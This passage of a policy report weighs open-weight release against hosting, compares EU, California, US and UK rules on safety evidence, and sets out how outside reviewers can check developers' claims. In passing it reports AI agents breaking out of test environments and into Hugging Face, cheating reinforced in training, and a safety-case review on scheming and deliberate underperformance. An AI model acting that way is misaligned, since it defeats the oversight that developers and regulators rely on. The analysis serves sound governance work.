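| Danger is less likely (p = 0.001) | 9 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Smaller loss (L = 100) | 8 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| Larger loss (L = 10,000) | −190 | 7.8 | −0.2 |
| Costlier delay (d = 9) | −10 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Withdrawal comes after half the loss | −10 | 7.8 | −0.2 |

If the other inputs keep their original values, waiting is better than publishing once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.2 per cent. A developer would need strong evidence to show that the chance is lower. For a modest model that could do only limited harm, publishing is only slightly better than waiting.

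Hosting is better than waiting only if the developer can withdraw the model before 10 per cent of the loss has occurred. This may be realistic for a harm that builds up gradually, such as a wave of fraud, but it is much less so if one conversation could supply the missing step in a weapons project. Waiting is also better if putting the model on more computers adds more than about a 5 per cent chance that someone steals a dangerous model and causes the full loss.

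Assuming a perfect test makes waiting look better than it is. If the test misses one in five dangerous models, waiting is worth only 3.8. If it misses two in five, the value falls just below zero, so waiting for the test is slightly worse than giving up the release at the start. If nobody runs a test, the delay reduces the value by 2 and provides no information. This matters for help with weapon design, because only a government laboratory can run a realistic test. A developer that postpones publication "to study nuclear risks" gains nothing from the delay unless such a laboratory has agreed to examine the model.

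Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, argues that each week of delay is also expensive, because companies recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market. It adds that developers learn how to improve safeguards mainly by watching large numbers of people use them. Both points support hosting a model early. The second doesn't support publishing weights, because a developer can't watch how people use their own copies or improve the safeguards on them.

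The inputs are guesses, because nobody can measure the chance that a new model will help cause a catastrophe. The calculation is still useful for locating disagreements. Two people who disagree about publishing a model may find that they roughly agree on its benefits but that their estimates of the possible loss differ tenfold.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights can reply that the calculation overstates the loss because it should count only the marginal risk of a release, and a dangerous user may already have another model that is nearly as good. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If those estimates are right, keeping a model closed delays open access to similar capabilities by months rather than years.

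But a short gap reduces the benefit of publishing as well as the harm. Suppose people would use a published model for two years, an equally capable open model would appear after four months anyway, and benefits and losses both build up evenly. Publishing now would then add only a sixth of each. In the original example, the value of publishing rises from −10 to about −1.7, so publishing is still worse than not releasing the model, though by less.

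Losses may also be concentrated in the first months. If a model can find flaws in common software, defenders need time to repair them before attackers have the same tool. A four-month head start could help them a great deal, and publishing immediately would remove it. The estimates also describe the best models that developers have chosen to publish so far. A company that published the best model in existence would close the gap itself, so it cannot use the gap to argue that its release changes little.

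A developer that relies on marginal risk has to compare the models on the specific use. The tests of Kimi K2.7 support a marginal-risk claim about one software vulnerability, but they are not evidence that Kimi matches Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting new ones. A gap between models in general capability or on cyber tasks also doesn't indicate how far apart they are on nuclear physics. If nobody has tested either model for a use, the marginal risk for that use is also unexamined.

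Open weights have a clearer advantage for outside research. The Commons committee heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access to models. With published weights, they can study a model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat others' experiments years later. During the 18 days when Fable 5 was offline, outsiders could not rerun any tests on it. A developer could allow some of this work by giving approved researchers deeper access to a hosted model, but the developer would still choose the researchers and could end their access.

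Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms and on the governments that regulate them. In *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, another group of British MPs, cited the US restrictions as an example of the risk of relying on allies for important technology. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that Britain could lose access "at the whim of its partners". The announcement does not call for open weights, but a downloaded model would address this fear. Competing firms could also build on it without the original developer's permission. Hyperdimensional also argues for broad access in general, on the political ground that a narrow group with sole access to the best models would probably consist of people who already have a lot of power.

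A hospital can keep using a downloaded model after a foreign government objects, and so can a weapons programme. Nobody has found a way to give hospitals this independence while denying it to weapons programmes. The decision to make a model downloadable therefore depends on what the model can do. If it couldn't help a weapons programme, this independence carries little risk.

Developers can also host a model first and publish its weights later. OpenAI took a related approach with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing it in stages because of fears about misinformation and publishing the full version that November. Techzine calls those fears laughable in hindsight, which may be right, but the delay was also short. Hosting the model first would show how ordinary users behave and which requests attackers try. It would give little evidence about people who retrain the model, so the developer would still need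 to run worst-case tests before publishing the weights.

### The UK committee's recommendation

*Guardrails for growth*, the report by the House of Commons committee that had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, lists ten weaknesses that ministers must address. One is insufficient safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee had heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled after people have copied and distributed them widely. The committee also wanted a new regulator with the power to delay or prohibit a release.

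The committee is right that copies make recall unreliable, but there is evidence that a British rule would not make people safer. Kimi K2.7, whose developer is in China, reproduced the attack that had alarmed the US government. Techzine argues that Washington could not make Chinese developers follow its standards, and that banning companies from hosting particular models would become an endless chase. The UK has less influence over those developers than the United States does. If Britain restricted only its own companies, dangerous users could still download a foreign model, and British researchers and firms would lose a domestic one.

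This is a strong argument against a national ban on open weights, but a weaker one against a duty to provide more evidence before an irreversible release. Foreign open models do not make the next release harmless, especially if it would be more capable than any of them. The calculation above supports asking for more evidence as the possible loss grows, so most small models would be unaffected. The committee also wants ministers to seek international cooperation on high-risk releases, but would not wait for other countries to agree before introducing domestic safeguards. A British rule could do the most good if it applied to the rare open model that was more capable than any already published.

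## What laws and regulators can require in the document

If Parliament adopted the UK committee's idea of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, it would have to specify what evidence a developer must provide. No law yet requires a full safety case for a frontier model. The EU and three US states require developers to write down some of what a safety case would contain, while the US federal government and the UK rely mostly on voluntary cooperation.

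### The EU's model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which normally means models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It must also keep technical documentation that covers its evaluation results, its method for identifying the model's limitations, and how it distributes the model. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights.

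The Act doesn't require the provider to use these facts to justify releasing the model. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, comes closer to requiring this. Under its safety and security chapter, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report, in which it explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what safety margin it left. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. It reports its evaluation results, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

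The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore assess nuclear weapons risk even if its own policy has no threshold for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But a company could try to satisfy this requirement with a few dozen questions on nuclear physics, and a regulator would notice the weakness only if it asked how those questions relate to real weapons work.

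The company must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The company can send the full report up to 15 working days later if it supplies a shorter version on time. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the company can release the model before any official has read it.

The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. US law on nuclear secrets could require the company to redact an American weapons laboratory's findings, so the AI Office may learn no more about them than the public does. The public receives at most a summary, from which the company can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards.

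The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. A company also risks a fine if it answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which can include leaving out an inconvenient test.

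### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their extra duties. Mätzler inferred that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

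In October, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken out of test environments, the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. On 6 November it sent them further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

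It seems premature to call the October step an investigation, as Punto Informatico does. In November Virkkunen said that information requests were the first step and that the Commission could still open investigations. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had not found any breach or imposed any penalty.

The Commission has spoken more strongly than it has acted. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Even a recall would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

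Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a court rejected that reading, the Commission could have trouble demanding evidence about a model that a company uses only internally.

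Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A developer required to report incidents can't report what it hasn't detected, such as a state's secret nuclear work.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to provide less argument than the EU code does, but to publish more of what they write. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

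The transparency report must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The list of uses isn't evidence of safety, and the law doesn't require developers to say which of those uses the assessments covered, so a reader may still be unable to tell which intended uses anyone tested.

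The law defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This may be why Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers nuclear threats even though its main policy has no threshold for them.

Two exceptions matter for nuclear and military uses. The first is lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer can leave the US armed forces' lawful use of its model out of the assessment. The second is information that people could find in a substantially similar form without an AI model. The Frontier Model Forum's specialists worried about models that combine harmless public documents into a plan for attacking a nuclear site. A developer might argue that the second exception covers such a plan because every fact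 in it was already public, and a court may have to decide whether the plan is "substantially similar" to the documents.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the office summaries of risk assessments on their internal use of their models.

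If a large developer fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, one such penalty is at most 0.005 per cent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The ban on misleading statements could still be useful, because a company that wrote "assessed for nuclear risk" after testing only whether its model refuses to discuss bombs might have trouble defending the phrase. But the ban excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it is much harder to apply to a company that didn't mention nuclear risk.

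In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence. Governments don't yet know which rules would work, and waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the companies claim. Ziosi and colleagues think much depends on choices California is making now, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate.

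The first of those choices affects whether readers can tell which uses went untested. If California accepts a framework that promises to "consider nuclear risks where appropriate", a developer could comply without explaining whether it ran a test. If the state expects the framework to name each risk in the law's definition and describe how the company assesses it, readers could see that a nuclear test was missing. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the outcome.

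California went further in 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the outside organisations that verify and audit AI systems. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also resembles SB 53 and adds annual audits from 2028. Until then, the three states mostly depend on developers to describe their own compliance.

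### Federal orders, promises and bills

No federal statute requires a release assessment. Under the June 2026 executive order, testing before release is voluntary and nobody has to publish the results. The ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) described the order as a response to cyber threats. A company's statement that the government reviewed its model under the order therefore does not show that the review covered nuclear risks.

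The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but a company that ignored it would break no law. In June, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline with a letter about export controls. The government can stop a model without first requiring its developer to explain publicly why it is safe.

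The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require large developers to publish model cards and risk-management frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is based on a June draft that called for two audits a year by organisations licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

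Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, likes the bill because auditors and companies would be held to the same standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proved unreliable. But Fathom also wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A missing evaluation of nuclear-relevant uses is such a gap, since nobody would know whether a catastrophe was near.

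Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. But on 30 November, Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have joined calls for an AI law, though Trump may oppose one.

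Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, release a report on each new model and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review them regularly. Companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

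Under the bill described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Those figures match California's, but the bill covers fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

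Help with a nuclear weapon is not on that list, although a cyberattack on a nuclear plant would be covered. If an evaluator found that a model gave amateurs serious help with uranium enrichment, the draft's 72-hour duty to report an "imminent enumerated risk" would apparently not apply, and the Commerce Department would have no ground to block the release. Adding nuclear weapons to the list would not be enough, because a weapons project can take years, so its harm is rarely imminent when a developer releases a model.

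Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticizes the draft more broadly. Evaluators would certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft would not require it to consider the harm of releasing it. The draft would also override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim does consider its provisions on company security and containment failures better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said that the company would revise the language on state laws.

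Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for tougher rules. His essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Developers would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for national security risks, among others, and regulators could block models that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

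Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would also keep civil liability, so a careless company could have to pay damages even if it had followed the rules. That would give developers a reason to examine uses that no regulator has listed. These principles are hard to reconcile with the October draft, and lawmakers can't tell which ones Anthropic would support in a bill until it publishes a new text. "National security" could include nuclear weapons, but the term is too vague for a developer to know which tests to run.

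### What the UK committee found missing

According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September that British law gives no public body the power to test a frontier model before release or to block it. The AI Security Institute tests models only because developers let it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) explains that this arrangement can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. At the committee's hearings, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers and Law reports that the companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

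The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to back their safety claims with evidence, undergo independently scrutinised assessments before deployment, and give outside evaluators meaningful access. Material changes to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. A new regulator, separate from the institute, could require independent verification, pause dangerous training, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would use the institute's technical evidence to decide which risks society should accept.

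A duty to substantiate safety claims could encourage developers to stay silent, because a developer that makes no claim about nuclear weapons has nothing to substantiate. To prevent this, Parliament would need to draft a bill that lists the severe harms on which every developer must take a position, even if only to say that it has no evidence.

On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that developers should disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He presented these as aims for an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, and they do not include a power to stop a release. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that the institute is due to propose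 international technical standards. Those could include a common format for stating what a developer did not test.

### Four items compared

The table compares the rules on four items that a reader needs to determine how far a safety claim extends. The first two rows describe duties that now apply, and the third describes a recommendation.

| | Evaluated scope | Known limitations | Downstream enhancements | Reversibility |
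|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Results for four named risks, including nuclear; no list of untested uses | How the developer looks for limitations; its uncertainties and assumptions | Conditions that would defeat the justification; updates after material changes | How the developer distributes the model, but not what it could undo |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments; intended and restricted uses | No separate statement, but a ban on misleading claims | New report when the developer substantially modifies the model | Nothing |
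| UK committee's proposal | Support for safety claims before deployment | Independent scrutiny of the evidence | New assessment after material changes | Stronger safeguards for irreversible releases |

Of these jurisdictions, only the EU now requires developers to address limitations and later enhancements in any depth. Part of that requirement comes from the code, and a company that refuses to sign the code can try to show compliance another way. Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to list the dangerous uses it didn't test, or to state how much of a release it could reverse.

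These rules would leave out some military uses of Tern, the invented model. Under the EU code, Tern's developer would have to assess whether the model helps with uranium enrichment and warhead simulations, because both fall under nuclear risk. The developer's own list marks warhead simulations as "unexamined", so the AI Office could ask why. But the code's four risks don't include choosing targets from drone images or planning fuel deliveries for an army, so the developer could omit both and still comply. Under California's law, it could also omit any lawful use by the US government.

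Lawmakers may not need a new statute to close some of these gaps. The AI Office can already request information, so it could ask each provider which parts of the four risks the provider left untested, and how quickly the provider and its hosts could withdraw the model. A provider that answered falsely could be fined. California could ask for similar detail in guidance on transparency reports, though it would have less power to compel an answer that SB 53 does not mention.

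### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Companies object that these documents are expensive and that requiring them favours the richest firms. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that OpenAI, which supports mandatory rules, could afford independent testing much more easily than a small rival. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as California does with a revenue threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes supervising AI somewhat as central banks supervise finance, would scale duties to a developer's importance and let others test products under relaxed rules.

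A developer's revenue is an imperfect measure of how dangerous its models are, because a small company can publish the weights of a capable model. The objection about cost applies mainly to testing, since a developer that has worked out which severe harms are plausible can quickly mark the ones it did not examine. A law could require every frontier developer to state what it tested and what it did not, and reserve expensive audits for the largest developers.

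If companies choose and pay their evaluators, lenient evaluators will attract more business, even when their pay doesn't depend on the result. Making evaluators' licences revocable helps only if someone later discovers that an audit was poor. In nuclear work that could take decades, so the licensing authority should also repeat a sample of audits itself.

A stronger objection is that a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, and a regulator that stores such accounts becomes a target for spies. Officials might also use the information against a company for political reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic's draft shows that the company fears rules enforced against it alone more than weak rules for everyone. That fear is understandable given how the government treated Anthropic in 2026. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests limiting what officials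 may use reports for, collecting as little data as possible, and making the powers expire unless lawmakers renew them.

These safeguards protect what a developer hands over, but they don't justify hiding that a test took place or what it covered. California's redaction rule is a good starting point because the developer has to explain what kind of material it removed. For a classified nuclear test, a regulator could require a statement like the one suggested for Tern's laboratory test and leave the detailed results with people who have clearance. The EU has a harder problem because American companies may be unable to share US nuclear secrets with it at all. It could ask a member state with nuclear weapons expertise to run its own test, but France, the only nuclear-armed member, might not want to share its methods.

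Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge what they receive. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, as Mätzler reports, and consults a panel of scientists. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that Britain can't manage AI safety without assembling the right skills, and its proposal would keep technical testing in an institute that already has many of those skills. Anthropic's draft would instead give the final decision to judges who need not defer to any specialist.

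A general AI regulator will probably never employ many people who understand weapon design. It can still check whether a document names the uses tested, gives the right model version and makes no claims without evidence. It would need a weapons laboratory to judge whether the tests covered the right questions.

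## How outside reviewers can check the claims

Reviewers can spot a claim with no evidence behind it by reading a document, but they need more access to check whether the evidence is sound. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. A reviewer can validate a claim by examining the evidence the developer offers, but finding a blind spot requires searching for evidence the developer left out or never gathered, which often means looking inside the company.

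### Seven checks in rising order of access

| Check | Access it needs | A false claim it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the argument for gaps | The document | "Assessed for nuclear risk", when the only test concerned refusals | Results that are wrong or invented |
| Confirm that the version tested is the version released | Records of the weights, filters and settings | Scores from an early snapshot, presented as the product's | A poor test of the right version |
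| Inspect raw results and logs | Transcripts and records of every run | A pass rate that leaves out failed runs | Anything nobody logged |
| Rerun a sample | The tests, and the model under the same settings | A score that nobody can reproduce | A test of the wrong skill |
| Run tests the developer has not seen | The model, with the questions kept secret | A good result that came from preparing for known questions | Uses the new tests don't cover |
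| Attempt misuse with safeguards on and off | The public version and an unfiltered one | "The model cannot do this", when only the filter stopped it | Methods open only to stronger attackers |
| Observe on site | Staff, internal systems and meetings | "We follow our own policy", when staff skip steps | Whatever the agreed scope excludes |

A reviewer can confirm the version with a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the code, so matching codes mean that the tested weights are the released weights. The reviewer needs to check the filters the same way, because a developer can put identical weights behind a weaker filter. With a hosted model, the reviewer also needs some assurance that customers are using the file with that code.

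A reviewer's approval should name the version of the document as well as the version of the model, because both can change. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and recorded how its reviews differed.

Incomplete logs can mislead reviewers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off the record of flagged messages, so a reviewer looking for flags would have found none and might have concluded that nobody had misused the models. The reviewer would have needed the raw transcripts to see what people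 had asked.

Rerunning a small sample of tests is more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. Suppose a developer reports that a filter blocked all 300 harmful requests, and a reviewer repeats 30 of them at random. If 30 of the 300 had actually got through, the sample would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. If only three had got through, it would do so about 27 per cent of the time. Even three failures in 300 would matter greatly to a claim about persistent attackers, so the reviewer should regrade every transcript where possible and save reruns for doubtful cases.

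Test questions are hard to keep secret because an evaluator who sends them through a developer's ordinary interface gives the developer a readable copy. The developer could then train on them or adjust a filter, so the questions are most useful the first time they are used.

Reviewers can test the inability argument with safeguards off and the safeguards argument with them on. The UK's AI Security Institute has had some of the access this requires. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which retells OpenAI's own account, describes the institute using non-public tools in weekly attacks on the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and an OpenAI agent.

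Reviewers who work on site still see only what their agreement with the developer allows. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. Their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI examined that itself and found that cheating had increased during a training run and that the training had then reinforced it, but outsiders could not check this finding.

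Apollo Research wants evaluators to examine training as well as the finished model, because a worrying tendency might appear during training and be hidden by the time of release. It proposes giving them access to intermediate versions, then to training data, and finally to records of how staff responded to warning signs. This access would help most with claims about a model's conduct. For a nuclear claim, the training data would probably be the most useful of the three, since a reviewer could check whether the developer had removed the documents it said it had.

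### Testing an "unexamined" label

A developer might mark a use "unexamined" after testing it and disliking the result, or by mistake, because the person who wrote the document did not know about another team's test. The published document looks the same in both cases.

Companies run many tests that they never report. MINT Research cites a finding that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4. A company that can choose which results to publish can make a model look better, or less dangerous, than a full record would.

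Suppose a reviewer wants to check the "unexamined" label on warhead simulations for Tern 3.0, the invented model. The reviewer could search several kinds of record:

- logs of evaluation runs, including abandoned ones
- stored question sets and the dates on which staff opened them
- invoices from outside specialists
- minutes and drafts from the release decision

The reviewer should also ask the testers, without their managers present, what they tested that the document leaves out.

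If a reviewer searches the developer's records on a use labeled "not evaluated" and finds 40 questions about warhead physics and a set of scores from three weeks before release, the label is false. The developer may reply that the questions were poor, which could be true, but it should then report the test and explain why it supports no conclusion. If the reviewer finds nothing, confidence in the label should rise, though someone may have deleted the results or run the test on a contractor's computers. Comparing records from different departments makes concealment harder, since a computing bill, for example, may show a long run for which no results survive.

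Developers could make this search much easier by registering each dangerous-capability test before running it, as medical researchers register clinical trials. A reviewer would then compare the register with the release assessment and ask about every registered test missing from the assessment.

The reviewer also needs permission to publish its findings. According to thezvi, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A reviewer who learned of an unreported test from an employee's remark would therefore need a document before publishing it as a finding. A regulator with legal power to demand records would be in a stronger position.

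### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Outside reviewers can change what a safety case supports just by reading it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's public argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, so lacking either would be enough to rule it out. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked both.

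Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons why a step might fail, and the author must resolve each one or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

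Barrett and colleagues first found that they could not tell what the safety case covered. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case did not make clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant a research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers also could not determine whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research.

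They then disputed Google DeepMind's reason for thinking that a model would need exceptional stealth, which was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither case required stealth, because one bad change passed through a trusted channel.

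CrowdStrike is the better example because its update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion limit. Both were accidents, so they do not show how often a deliberate saboteur would escape notice. But they undermine the premise that causing severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans.

The reviewers weighed each test result by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, suppose Tern's low enrichment score had a 90 per cent chance of occurring if the model could not help, and a 60 per cent chance if it could help but the testers had prompted it badly. A reviewer who began undecided would then be only 60 per cent confident that the model could not help (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades instead of numbers because the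 probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on tasks Google DeepMind designed, but weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. Support for the claims about situational awareness was likewise moderate for the tests and weak for actual use. The safety case began with a broad claim about severe harm, but after the review it supported a narrower one about one model's behaviour on particular tests. It did not cover harm from human misuse, mistakes, or misuse combined with scheming.

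Some of the criticism may be too demanding. The reviewers held what may have been a research paper to the standard for a deployment decision. They also faulted it for not proving that the model hadn't underperformed on purpose, though such proof may not yet be possible. They praised Google DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, which gave them more to criticise than a vaguer document would have.

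Barrett and colleagues ask developers to disclose:

- the decision the case supports, the exact system and where people will use it
- the full design of each test, and how the developer chose its thresholds
- a log of possible hazards, and the risk that remains after safeguards
- the weakest parts of the argument, and evidence that would overturn it
- changes to the model or its use that would invalidate the case

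Developers should let reviewers run tests and inspect transcripts where possible. If a developer must withhold evidence, such as the results of an evaluation of nuclear-relevant uses, it should disclose that the evidence exists and explain which claim depends on it. Readers would then at least know that the published argument is incomplete.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* says the aircraft had a safety case written by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* says the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

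*The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry that the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that competent work on the safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Those who prepared the safety case therefore started from the conclusion they were meant to test and had little reason to search hard for dangers.

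An AI developer could make the same mistake by arguing that a new model is safe because it is similar to the last one, which caused no known disaster. That record is even weaker evidence of safety than the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, because help to a secret weapons programme is easier to miss than a crash.

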